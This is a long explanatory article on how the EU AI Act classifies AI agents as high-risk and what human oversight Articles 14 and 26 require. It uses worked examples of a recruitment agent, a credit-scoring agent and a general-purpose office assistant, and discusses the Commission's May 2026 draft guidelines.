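# Which AI agents must have human oversight under the EU AI Act, and which fall outside its high-risk list

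## How the Act decides which AI systems need human oversight

The Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, hereafter the Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service last updated in October 2026, divides them into four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and all other systems, which pose minimal or no risk.

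The human oversight requirements in Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can follow what it does, override it and stop it. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Article 26 requires the deployer, meaning whoever uses the system under its own authority, such as an employer or a ministry, to appoint people who are able to oversee it.

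The Act decides whether an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions with limited human direction, needs human oversight based on its task, and it uses a list to set which tasks count. For example, two agents might run on the same model, with the same tools and the same freedom to act without asking. An employer uses one to rank job applicants, while the other sets a company's annual budget. Once the high-risk rules apply, the ranking agent must have trained human overseers who can halt it, but Article 14 does not require oversight of the budget agent.

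### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 sets the test for whether an AI system is high-risk. A system can qualify through a product route or because its use is on a list. The most detailed reading of the test is the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026.

Article 6(1) covers AI in goods that EU safety law already regulates. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a copy from shortly before the 2026 amendments, an AI system must meet two conditions to be high-risk. It must be a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product. The product must also need a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks before sale that it meets the legal requirements. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification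 Of High-Risk AI Systems* lists toys, radio equipment and medical devices among the goods covered. It also reports that, under the Commission's draft, the AI system is still high-risk when the law lets the manufacturer choose to check the product itself against agreed technical standards.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) narrowed this route. Under its Recital 7, a system has a safety function when its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The recital excludes systems that serve only user assistance, efficiency, convenience or automation. The Commission's draft guidelines use the older definition, under which a dangerous failure was enough by itself. Mondaq gives the example of software that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance. The provider may describe it as an efficiency feature, but the draft includes it because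 a fault could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion. The final guidelines will have to settle how much of that reading survives the new definition. The Omnibus also moved machinery to a section of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. Requirements for AI in machines, including human oversight, are to reach manufacturers through the EU's machinery law by 2 August 2028.

An agent that reads CVs, moves money between departments or writes policy papers is seldom part of a toy or a medical device. For agents in offices and ministries nearly everything turns on Article 6(2), which places in the class the AI systems that Annex III refers to. Annex III has eight areas, and within each area it names particular uses. The headings of the European Commission's draft guidelines give a compact map of them:

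| Area | Uses that Annex III names, in short |
|---|---|
| 1. Biometrics | Remote identification of people; categorising people by biometric data; emotion recognition |
| 2. Critical infrastructure | Safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity |
| 3. Education and vocational training | Admission and assignment to institutions; evaluating learning outcomes; assessing the right level of education; detecting prohibited behaviour by students |
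| 4. Employment, workers' management and access to self-employment | Recruitment and selection; managing work-related relationships |
| 5. Essential private services, essential public services and benefits | Eligibility for public assistance; creditworthiness; risk and pricing in life and health insurance; emergency calls and dispatch |
| 6. Law enforcement | Risk of becoming a victim of crime; polygraphs; reliability of evidence; risk of offending or reoffending; profiling in criminal investigations |
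| 7. Migration, asylum and border control | Polygraphs; risk assessment of people who seek to enter or stay; examining asylum, visa and residence applications; identifying people |
| 8. Administration of justice and democratic processes | Assisting judicial authorities and alternative dispute resolution; influencing elections or referendums |

The high-risk list contains 25 uses, counting the six branches of infrastructure as one. According to paragraph 65 of the draft guidelines, the list is exhaustive, and only the European Commission can change it, through a special procedure with its own conditions. The areas only group the uses, so operating in an area does not by itself put a system on the list. For example, a chatbot that answers employees' questions about the holiday calendar operates in the field of employment, but it is not on the list because it neither selects nor manages people.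 The Commission presents this narrowness as an advantage because it spares "the majority of AI systems falling within the areas" the cost of the high-risk rules.

Most of the listed uses also involve a decision about an identifiable person, such as an applicant, pupil, borrower or asylum seeker. Several explicitly mention "natural persons", so according to paragraph 74 of the draft guidelines, a system that assesses only companies falls outside those uses. Infrastructure is the clear exception, since a failing water network harms whoever depends on it. Annex III has no entry for budgeting, which shifts money among departments and projects. A budget may eventually lead to many people losing their jobs, but it doesn't contain a decision about any of them individually.

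### Intended purpose and the human in the loop

Whether a system falls under one of the Act's listed uses depends on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as stated in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. The provider's unstated intentions do not matter, and neither does how one customer happens to use the product. Article 3(13) has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose that the provider should have anticipated.

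The European Commission reads "intended to be used", the wording in nearly all of Annex III, as meaning the same as "intended purpose" (paragraph 77; the entries on remote biometric identification and emergency calls use other wording). Providers must classify their own systems when they place them on the EU market or put them into service, before anyone has used them. National market surveillance authorities supervise this. A system can be high-risk even if a listed use is not its only or main purpose. Marketing an agent for every kind of office work can be enough to put it in that class, unless the sales material consistently rules out the listed uses.

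In paragraph 75 of its draft, the Commission assesses an agent's components as a single system if they call on one another and their linked actions together serve a listed purpose. In that case, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by presenting each component as a harmless module. Customers can also become providers. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a lawyers' commentary on the draft, gives the example of an organisation that takes on a provider's duties by creating its own agent to sift CVs, even though it may have developed none of the underlying technology.

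Under paragraph 70 of the draft guidelines, an AI system's intended purpose alone determines whether it is high-risk, and human involvement "has no effect on the classification". For example, a recruitment agent that sends rejection letters on its own and one that only proposes a ranking for a manager to approve are both high-risk, because both are intended for selecting job applicants. The European Commission reasons that oversight is a requirement for systems already classified as high-risk, and that a person at the end of the process does not alter what the system is for.

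Human involvement can affect a system's classification only through Article 6(3), which exempts some systems with a listed use from the high-risk category, for instance those that perform only a narrow procedural task. Under paragraph 71, the type and degree of human involvement can help a provider show that its system's task is procedural or preparatory, or that the system merely improves work a person has already finished. Because the involvement is only evidence about the task, adding a mandatory human sign-off to the instructions without changing the task does not help a system qualify for the exemption.

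Adding a human reviewer cannot take a system out of the high-risk class, and the same premise implies that removing one cannot make a system high-risk, though the Commission does not say so explicitly. The company with the budget agent could remove every approval step and let the agent commit funds overnight, and the agent would still be unlisted. The Act's definition of an AI system, in Article 3(1), includes the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Article 14 also uses autonomy as a measure of how much oversight a high-risk system needs, but the word does not occur in Article 6.

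Classifying systems by intended purpose rather than autonomy has practical advantages. A provider can write down a purpose, and an authority can check it, before anyone uses the product. Autonomy comes in degrees and can depend on settings the customer controls, so a provider might not know at the time of sale how autonomous its agent will be. A test based on human involvement would also exempt a system whose token reviewer clicks "approve" every two seconds. The objection is that much of the risk from agents comes from how much they do unsupervised, and the Act considers this only for systems already on the high-risk list. A list of subjects works well if the harm comes mostly from what is being decided, such as someone's job or loan. If the harm instead grows with the amount of control people give up, whatever the subject, the list uses the wrong criterion, or only one of the two it needs.

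### What Article 14 requires

Human oversight is one of several obligations on the provider of a high-risk system. Data Protection Report also lists risk management, detailed technical documentation, a conformity assessment, the CE mark and registration in an EU database. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the five-paragraph oversight provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, after the Omnibus.

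Article 14(1) requires providers to design and build high-risk AI systems, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. A system that nobody can follow while it runs does not meet this requirement, even if its results are good.

Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. These include risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as from the intended purpose. Misuse does not count when a provider classifies a system, but once the system is classified as high-risk, its overseers have to be ready for misuse. This aim also helps explain why the budget agent is not on the high-risk list. An agent that ruins its company does a great deal of damage, but most of it is not damage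 to anyone's health, safety or fundamental rights.

Autonomy first matters in Article 14(3), which requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use" of the system. An agent that ranks applicants and then writes to them, schedules interviews and closes the file therefore needs stronger measures than a tool that only prints a ranked list. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 14(3) doesn't specify how many checks or people a given degree of autonomy requires. The provider makes that judgement first, and an authority may later disagree.

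Under Article 14(4) the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it are able, so far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much, especially where the system gives recommendations for human decisions;
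- to interpret the output correctly;
- to decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse what it has produced;
- to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The item on automation bias is weaker than the rest because it covers only awareness of the tendency. A reviewer can know about automation bias and still approve rankings just as quickly. To resist it, an overseer needs time, information that did not come from the system, and some freedom to disagree, and most of that depends on the deployer. The last two items are hard to apply to agents for a different reason. The drafters seem to have had in mind a system whose output a person accepts or rejects, but an agent may have already acted on its output. A rejection letter that has been sent is hard to reverse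 in any way that helps the applicant, and stopping halfway through a batch leaves some people with an answer and others without. A stop button is therefore of little use for such a system unless the provider has also built in pauses before irreversible steps. Article 14(3) seems to support requiring such pauses, since it ties the oversight measures to the system's level of autonomy, but it does not mention them.

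Article 14(5) adds a special rule for remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance from their face or other bodily features. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this double check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it considers the check disproportionate. This exception covers many of the uses public authorities would want such systems for. Article 14(5) is the only part of Article 14 that requires human confirmation before an action is taken. For the other listed uses, including recruitment, Article 14 requires that people be able to monitor the system and intervene, but not that they approve each result, though other law may require this.

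Article 26(2), as given in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to appoint overseers who are competent, trained for the task and have the authority to carry it out, and to give them the support they need. An untrained intern lacks the required competence, and a trained clerk who must ask the head of department before overruling the system lacks the authority. An overseer who has authority but must handle two hundred cases an hour arguably lacks support. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the measures the provider has indicated, so the Act sets no staffing ratio.

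Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months where they control them. If they have reason to think that the system, used as instructed, presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. Employers must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and where a system in an Annex III area makes or assists decisions about people, the deployer must inform those people. For the ranking agent, this means that applicants are told about it, someone with authority oversees it, and its logs are kept for at least six months. Articles 14 and 26 do not guarantee any of this for the people who depend on the budget.

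### What applies outside the class

Parts of the Act still apply to systems outside the high-risk class. The prohibitions apply to everyone, and two lighter duties extend well beyond Annex III.

Article 4 concerns AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to deal sensibly with AI, and applies to providers and deployers of AI systems at any risk level. It originally required them to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council judged that this did not suit every kind of organisation and particularly burdened smaller firms, and the Omnibus softened it. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them. According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), they no longer have to guarantee that each individual reaches a certain level.

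Article 50, on transparency, requires disclosure when people interact with an AI system. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, it has applied since 2 August 2026 without postponement. Article 50(2) also requires providers of generative AI to mark their systems' output, but the Omnibus gave them until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems already on the market before that August date.

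Neither duty amounts to oversight. A supplier who learns that it is negotiating with a machine gains no means of stopping it, and an accountant who has taken a course on AI gains no authority to overrule the agent that drew up the budget. A prudent company will give its accountant that authority, and company law, data protection law or a contract may push it to do so, but the Act's oversight articles do not.

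### Dates and the status of the guidelines

The Act does not yet require human oversight of the ranking agent either. The high-risk rules were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to regulated products a year later. The Digital Omnibus, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for products. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, records that the Omnibus appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, nine days before the Annex III rules were due to apply.

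Recital 40 of the European Parliament and Council's text gives the reasons: technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. A provider who follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has referenced in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and as of October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. A provider building an effective stop function for an agent therefore has no finished harmonised standard to follow.

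Some listed systems will remain exempt even after December 2027, because Article 111(2) gives a grace period to high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, for as long as their design does not change significantly. Recital 39 of the Omnibus applies this by type and model, so if one unit was lawfully sold before the cut-off, later units of the same type and model are covered too. For systems intended for public authorities, the grace period ends on 2 August 2030 at the latest, according to paragraph 449 of the draft guidelines. Agents will probably lose the exemption sooner than most software because their providers revise them so often, but the recital has no test for when a new underlying model counts as a significant design change.

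Article 6(5) required the Commission to issue its guidelines on high-risk classification by 2 February 2026, but the draft came out only in May. The consultation on it was to close on 23 June, though the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of 2026. No final version could be found as of early December, so every paragraph number here refers to the draft of 19 May.

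The guidelines are a draft and may still change. Even the final version will not be binding, because paragraph 6 leaves authoritative interpretation to the Court of Justice of the European Union. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard expects national market surveillance authorities to follow the guidelines, which will matter to most providers long before any case reaches the Court. The guidelines cover only classification. In paragraph 4, the European Commission says later guidelines will address how providers and deployers are to meet the high-risk requirements, including Article 14.

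## An agent that screens job applicants and scores borrowers

Annex III fits decisions about hiring and consumer lending best. In both, software assesses an identifiable person, who may miss out on a job or a mortgage if the assessment is wrong. An employer might use one agent to read CVs, rank the candidates and book interviews with the best of them, and a bank might use another to score loan applicants. Point 4(a) of Annex III covers recruitment and point 5(b) covers creditworthiness, so there is little doubt that both agents are high-risk. It is harder to decide which parts of each job put the agent on the list, because a provider can sell the parts separately or claim an exemption for some of them.

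### The steps of recruitment

Point 4(a) covers AI used to recruit or select people, in particular to place targeted job advertisements, analyse and filter applications, and evaluate candidates. The European Commission reads these terms broadly in its draft guidelines. Recruitment starts when an employer begins to look for possible candidates, even before a formal procedure opens, and lasts until the two sides conclude a contract (paragraph 246). Selection includes choosing freelancers and other self-employed people who compete for assignments. A system counts as evaluating candidates if it "appreciably influences" the decision, even if it does not decide who gets the job (paragraph 254).

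Some steps in hiring don't meet that description. The draft's examples are enough to classify most of what a hiring agent might do, assuming for now that a separate system handles each step and does nothing else.

| Step | Class if a system does only this | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a job description from tasks and qualifications a recruiter has set | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Working out the qualifications itself, then judging CVs against them | High-risk | Substantially affects who can succeed |
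| Searching social media and CV databases for suitable people | High-risk | Filters and identifies candidates |
| Organising CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt | Limited function, no material effect on selection |
| Checking a bar membership number against the official register | Exempt | Confirms a fact and nothing more |
| Scoring or ranking applicants | High-risk | Primary input for the shortlist |
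| Background checks that produce a risk score | High-risk | Profiles the applicant |
| Booking interviews and sending reminders | Exempt | Purely logistical |

The rows differ in whether the system only handles information or also evaluates it. A tool that converts file formats or sorts degrees into standard categories prepares material for someone else to assess. Once it produces suitability scores, or competence profiles on which shortlisting depends, it is filtering applicants, whatever the provider calls it (paragraph 253). The searchable CV database is close to that line, because it would probably be ranking candidates if its search function returned them in order of fit.

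Whether point 4(a) covers a tool also depends on who controls it. It does not cover an agent that a candidate uses to rank vacancies or tailor a CV to one of them, because the candidate starts the process and the employer has no part in it. An employment agency's system that suggests vacancies to jobseekers is high-risk, even if it uses the same software, because its output affects which openings they see.

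### Scoring people and scoring companies

Point 5(b) lists systems intended either to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or to establish their credit score. The Act defines neither term. The European Commission takes creditworthiness to mean a person's ability and willingness to pay what they owe, and a credit score to mean a number, rank or label that represents it. A system is high-risk even if a different organisation uses the score, as when a mortgage lender or phone company relies on a credit agency's results.

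An agent can do much of the work around a loan without being classed as high-risk, such as helping people fill in the application, valuing the collateral, monitoring existing loans for the bank's internal risk control or handling complaints about a refusal. Pricing a loan is also not high-risk, even if the price draws on a credit score, but a system that scores and prices in one integrated process is high-risk (paragraph 300). Annex III exempts systems whose main purpose is detecting financial fraud, such as forged income statements, even if their results later feed into the credit assessment. A loan agent that handles everything from the application form to the interest rate is high-risk because it scores the borrower.

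The draft also limits point 5(b) to credit that counts as an essential private service. This includes mortgages, ordinary loans and credit card limits, but not leisure or travel loans, premium credit cards or margin trading. To stay outside the high-risk class, a provider has to show that its system serves only non-essential credit (paragraph 305). A bank that uses one scoring agent for all its lending cannot show this. But a provider could sell an agent that scores only holiday loans and stay outside the class, even if the agent scored the same people on the same data as a mortgage system.

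A more important limit is the phrase "natural persons", which excludes systems that score only companies. A system that scores both companies and people is still high-risk (paragraph 74). The European Commission says point 5(b) also does not apply when a lender assesses an owner who backs a loan to a company, because the company is the main beneficiary. Sole traders are harder to classify. Under paragraph 73, they count as natural persons in their business activity, but in the example that follows, scoring the owner of an unincorporated business is not an evaluation of a natural person when the system uses only business data. The result therefore depends on the data, which is odd because the test is otherwise based on purpose.

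A similar limit applies to recruitment. A system that compares tenders is not high-risk merely because a self-employed person might submit one, provided it judges the proposal and does not in effect select or exclude the person. Limiting these categories to systems that judge people fits a law about fundamental rights. But a company that is refused a loan because of a bad score may lay off staff, and Article 14 does not require anyone to oversee the agent that refused it.

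### The Article 6(3) filter

The exemptions in the table come from Article 6(3), often called the filter. A system with a listed use is not high-risk if it meets any one of four conditions, because it is then considered not to materially influence the outcome of a decision. Once a condition holds, the system counts as posing no significant risk without a separate assessment, even though certain risks may remain (paragraph 88). The European Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, since they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights.

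- Under condition (a), the system performs a narrow procedural task. In a visa office, software may scan documents, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It loses the exemption if it hides documents, labels them "useful" or "less useful", or suggests next steps.
- Under condition (b), it improves the result of a human activity that is already complete. It may flag errors or contradictions in finished work, but it may not produce a materially different result or change anyone's legal or economic position.
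- Under condition (c), it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. One example is an audit of earlier hiring decisions, based on anonymised data, that looks for bias. Its findings may lead a person to change an earlier decision, but only after a proper human review that considers all the elements of the original assessment.
- Under condition (d), it prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. A tool may give a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines. A tool that recommends an outcome in a particular case is no longer preparing.

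The ranking agent fails all four conditions because it makes value judgements, acts before any human has finished an assessment, and recommends particular people. An employer could have a recruiter rank the candidates first and the agent revise the ranking afterwards, but this would not meet condition (b) if the agent's list were substantially different. An agent that only flagged inconsistencies might still fail on a separate ground, profiling.

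A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles natural persons, even when it meets one of the four conditions for exemption. The definition of profiling comes from EU data protection law and has three elements: automated processing, of personal data, to evaluate personal aspects of someone. AI systems always meet the first, so the provider has to check the other two. Evaluation includes predicting a person's performance at work, economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Credit scoring is therefore profiling, and ranking applicants by how well they are likely to do the job nearly always is too. Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling if no prediction or judgement follows from it.

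The profiling rule applies even if the people profiled are not the applicants. In one of the draft's examples, a system looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions and evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics in the process. It might have been exempt under condition (c) if it had not profiled the recruiters. The European Commission does not explain why the Act treats profiling so strictly. The reason seems to be that the filter is for systems that do not affect the substance of a decision, and a profile is already a judgement of the person. The rule also means that a provider cannot use a loan officer's final decision to argue that a credit score is merely preparatory.

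### Who applies the filter, and the public register

The provider applies the filter to its own system. Before putting the system on the market, it must document an assessment that states the system's intended purpose, why Annex III covers it, which condition it meets and why, and why it does no profiling. No authority approves the assessment in advance. An authority can ask for it at any time, re-examine the classification, order corrections, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to get around the rules (paragraphs 116 and 117).

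The provider must also register the exempted system in a public EU database. Recital 22 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, keeps this duty and calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The regulation shortens the required entry by deleting points 7 and 9 from the relevant section of Annex VIII. Since the duty is part of Article 6(4), it applies to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. An employer that buys a CV database can then check whether the vendor has claimed an exemption and ask to see the reasoning. If a provider decides that Annex III does not cover its system at all, it has no duty under Article 6(4) to document or register that decision, so the employer will have nothing to look up.

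Self-classification is harder than the hiring examples may suggest. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), which analyses how well the Act suits agents, cites a 2023 study by the appliedAI Initiative in which experts examined 106 uses of AI and could not conclusively classify nearly 40 percent of them. That share may well be lower today, because the study predates both the final Act and the draft guidelines. The paper still identifies uncertain cases among agents, such as a legal agent that analyses leases and, once a dispute reaches court, does something close to evaluating evidence for a judge.

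### Agents that work together

A provider might use the table above to split its hiring agent into parts that look exempt. It could sell one agent that reads CVs, another that matches them to the job and a third that books interviews, and claim an exemption for the first and third. Paragraph 75 is meant to prevent this. It counts linked components as one system when their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. If the matching agent relies on the CV reader's output, the CV reader therefore loses the exemption it would have had on its own.

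Under paragraph 76, a procedural or preparatory function keeps its exemption if it is genuinely separable from the high-risk system and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. The booking agent could qualify if the employer bought it separately and it only finds times for people a recruiter has already chosen, because it then has no effect on the choice. If it instead works down the ranked list until the interview slots run out, it helps decide who gets an interview and probably belongs to the single system.

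Paragraph 90 is worded less carefully. It denies the exemption to a component of a larger system that influences individual decisions in a listed use, or to one that is part of "complex interconnected systems, such as agentic AI systems", without repeating that the agents together must serve a listed purpose. Read literally, this means a CV-formatting tool would lose its exemption as soon as someone connected it to other agents, whatever they did. This may just be loose drafting. The paragraph also wrongly refers to paragraph 72, on natural persons; the intended reference is evidently paragraph 75.

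Even the literal reading does not add any function to Annex III, because the filter concerns only systems that already have a listed use. Under paragraph 75, agents count as one system only where their linked actions "serve in conjunction an intended high-risk purpose". Suppose a retailer has one agent that forecasts sales, another that sets prices and a third that orders stock. Annex III does not list these functions, even in combination, so assessing the agents as one system would not make them high-risk. If the retailer adds the agent that ranks job applicants to the same network, that agent and whatever feeds it become one high-risk system. The pricing agent stays outside that system as long as it is separable and contributes nothing to hiring.

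Agents that choose their own tools make this rule harder to apply. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an agent that manages an entire recruitment process and has broad discretion over how it filters candidates and which tools it uses to review their credentials. The provider has to classify the agent before selling it, when the full set of components may not exist yet. The recruitment agent is high-risk in any case, but the company behind a general document checker that the agent calls may never learn that its product now contributes to hiring decisions.

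### What oversight can achieve for these two agents

From December 2027 the employer and the bank will both need overseers under Articles 14 and 26. Article 27 also requires anyone who deploys a credit-scoring system for individuals, including the bank, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using it. The assessment must cover the groups the system is likely to affect, the specific risks to them and what the deployer will do if those risks occur. An employer has to do this for a hiring system only if it is a public body or a private provider of public services. Gardhouse and colleagues consider Article 27's scope narrow, and add that one-off or periodic assessments suit agents badly because an agent's behaviour may change between them.

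Their main objection to Article 14 is that it depends on a kind of control that people may not have over agents. An overseer is supposed to follow the system while it works, but agents can operate in groups and faster than any person, and people have a limited understanding of how agents reach decisions. Among emergency measures, a kill switch needs someone to specify in advance which events should trigger it, which is often impossible for an agent acting in novel situations. A rollback needs a safe earlier state, which some actions don't leave. Close supervision also costs money and removes much of the reason for using an agent.

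These objections apply less to ranking and scoring than to most things agents do, because a person can examine a ranked list or a credit score before anyone acts on it. Speed is no obstacle if the employer or bank is willing to wait. The objections become stronger when the agent acts on its own results, for instance by giving away the last interview slot. For the hiring agent, a built-in pause therefore fits most naturally between the ranking and the first message to a candidate.

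Gardhouse and colleagues also see a gap between the duties of providers and deployers. A provider must build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, but Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act as not requiring the deployer to implement the specified measures. They argue that the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) requires only passive observation, and suspension when a risk appears. The gap is probably smaller than they suggest. Deployers must follow the instructions for use, and Article 26(3) lets them decide how to carry out the provider's measures, which would make little sense if they did not have to carry them out. But a provider's instructions can lack detail, and a provider that wants to sell to busy recruiters has a reason to keep them that way.

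A company that builds a hiring agent on another firm's language model must help overseers understand the agent's limitations and notice failures. To do that, it also needs to know a good deal about the model. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not require model developers to disclose enough detail.

### Whether reviewers correct the machine

A reviewer with the time and power to change a ranking may still accept it as it is, and the European Commission seems to expect this. In its background-check example, human review is formally part of the process, but the system's output heavily influences which candidates advance. In another example, caseworkers at an employment agency may rely heavily on the rankings because they have so many applications to get through. These examples illustrate why such systems are high-risk and are not findings, but they describe the conditions under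 which many overseers will work.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson et al., 2025), a University of Washington study, concludes that biased recommendations from a language model alter people's hiring decisions and limit their autonomy. If that carries over to real recruitment, a human reviewer may pass on the model's bias. The resulting decision could be harder to challenge than an automatic one, because a person appears to have checked it.

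A reviewer who looks at one case at a time also cannot see some kinds of bias, which show up only in statistics over many applicants. Gardhouse and colleagues recall that Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool after discovering that it systematically ranked down CVs that mentioned women's activities. Someone checking a single ranking would see only that an applicant came fourteenth, which might be reasonable. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but Article 14 does not say that overseers must receive figures on how the system treats different groups.

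The best defence of Article 14 is that Article 26(2) requires overseers to have competence, training and authority. Such overseers may do better than someone who is handed a list and asked to approve it. No study can yet have measured how overseers perform under this requirement, because it does not apply until December 2027.

There is some indirect evidence for the reply. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both*, compared the fairness of human, AI and combined recruiting. Human recruiters produced candidate lists that were fairer with regard to gender than the lists from AI alone, and more human deliberation led to fairer outcomes. Kaya and Bogers conclude that human oversight is important for reducing bias in algorithmic hiring. The result is encouraging, but it concerns only gender, and drawing up a list is a different job from reviewing a finished one. The comparison also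 does not show whether recruiters would judge as well after seeing the AI's answer first, which is the situation the Washington experiment gives reason to worry about.

The finding about deliberation is the more useful one for an employer, because it suggests giving recruiters more time for each application. The employer could also ask recruiters to read a sample of applications and form a view before they see the agent's ranking. Articles 14 and 26 don't require a minimum time per case or that order of work. A provider could write both into its instructions for use, and the employer would then have to follow them.

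## A general-purpose assistant sold for any office task

Many employers already pay for an office assistant that writes emails, summarises contracts and answers questions about spreadsheets. A recruiter can upload forty CVs to it and ask for the best five, so an employer can rank applicants with AI without buying a hiring agent. Software sold for ranking applicants is high-risk, but the assistant's vendor may have promised help with any office task without mentioning recruitment.

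Products like this are general-purpose AI systems, which can serve many purposes and run on a general-purpose AI model, meaning one able to do a wide range of tasks. Organisations regularly ask whether such tools are automatically high-risk, according to the law firm DLA Piper's commentary *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), which gives Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and Harvey as examples. If the assistant is high-risk, the vendor has to design it for oversight under Article 14 and the employer has to appoint overseers under Article 26. If it is not, the employer may end up with both duties for a product it did not build and cannot change.

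### How the draft guidelines classify the assistant

The European Commission addresses general-purpose systems in paragraph 12 of its draft. The test uses the vendor's own materials and has five steps:

1. The relevant materials are the instructions for use, contracts, terms of service, usage policy, promotional and sales material, and technical documentation. Article 3(12) does not name contracts, terms of service or usage policies, so the Commission's list is longer than the Act's.
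2. The materials must present the system as "broadly applicable across a generality of contexts and functions". A promise of help with any office task clearly does.
3. If the materials do not consistently limit the system's application or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission treats its intended purpose as including those uses, and the system is high-risk.
4. The Commission adds that this is so "in particular" where the high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do. An assistant that reads and compares documents can easily rank CVs, while one that only transcribes meetings cannot.
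5. A sentence in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses is not enough if the vendor's examples, positioning or overall presentation promote them. Limits must be clear, concrete and coherent in all the materials.

If the vendor's terms forbid recruitment but its website shows a manager using the assistant to shortlist candidates, the assistant is high-risk. It is not high-risk if the terms, manual, website and sales presentations all exclude the uses on the high-risk list and nothing contradicts them. The classification is less clear if the vendor keeps the slogan "any office task" but excludes those uses everywhere else. Ranking applicants is an office task, so an authority could call the exclusion incoherent. The vendor would be safer if it qualified the slogan too.

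A vendor that excludes the listed uses may also lose customers. DLA Piper notes that many general-purpose providers explicitly market their products for human resources, recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions, and concludes that an exclusion in the terms of service may not help them.

### Whether paragraph 12 contradicts paragraph 77

Under paragraph 77 of the draft, a system whose intended purpose does not include a listed use cannot be high-risk under Article 6(2). This does not exempt an assistant sold for every office task merely because its vendor never mentioned hiring. In paragraph 77, the European Commission refers to its earlier section on intended purpose, where paragraph 12 determines whether a broad description includes a listed use. A vendor that promises help with every office task has also promised help with ranking applicants.

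The wording about feasible and foreseeable uses is a bigger problem because it echoes the Act's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse". DIHK, the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce, objects that paragraph 12 makes it hard to distinguish such misuse from the intended purpose. If foreseeability were enough by itself, a vendor could exclude recruitment everywhere it describes its assistant and still have a high-risk product, because recruiters would predictably ignore the exclusion.

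The Commission probably does not mean feasible use to be a separate ground for the presumption. The sentence on feasible uses follows the one about broad presentation without consistent limits, and seems to describe where the presumption is strongest. If the Commission replaced "in particular" with "only", feasibility would clearly narrow the presumption.

BSA, a trade association for business software companies, wants the Commission to delete the sentence so that intended purpose remains the test. The deletion would probably help its members less than they hope, because the rest of paragraph 12 would still make an assistant sold for any office task high-risk. Without the reference to feasibility, the paragraph could also cover assistants poorly suited to the listed uses.

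### When the employer becomes the provider

If the vendor has consistently excluded the listed uses but the employer ranks CVs with the assistant anyway, the employer becomes the system's provider. Article 25(1)(c) gives that status to a company that modifies the intended purpose of a system not classified as high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The employer must then meet the design requirements of Article 14 and the provider's other duties. It also has a deployer's duties because it uses the system itself.

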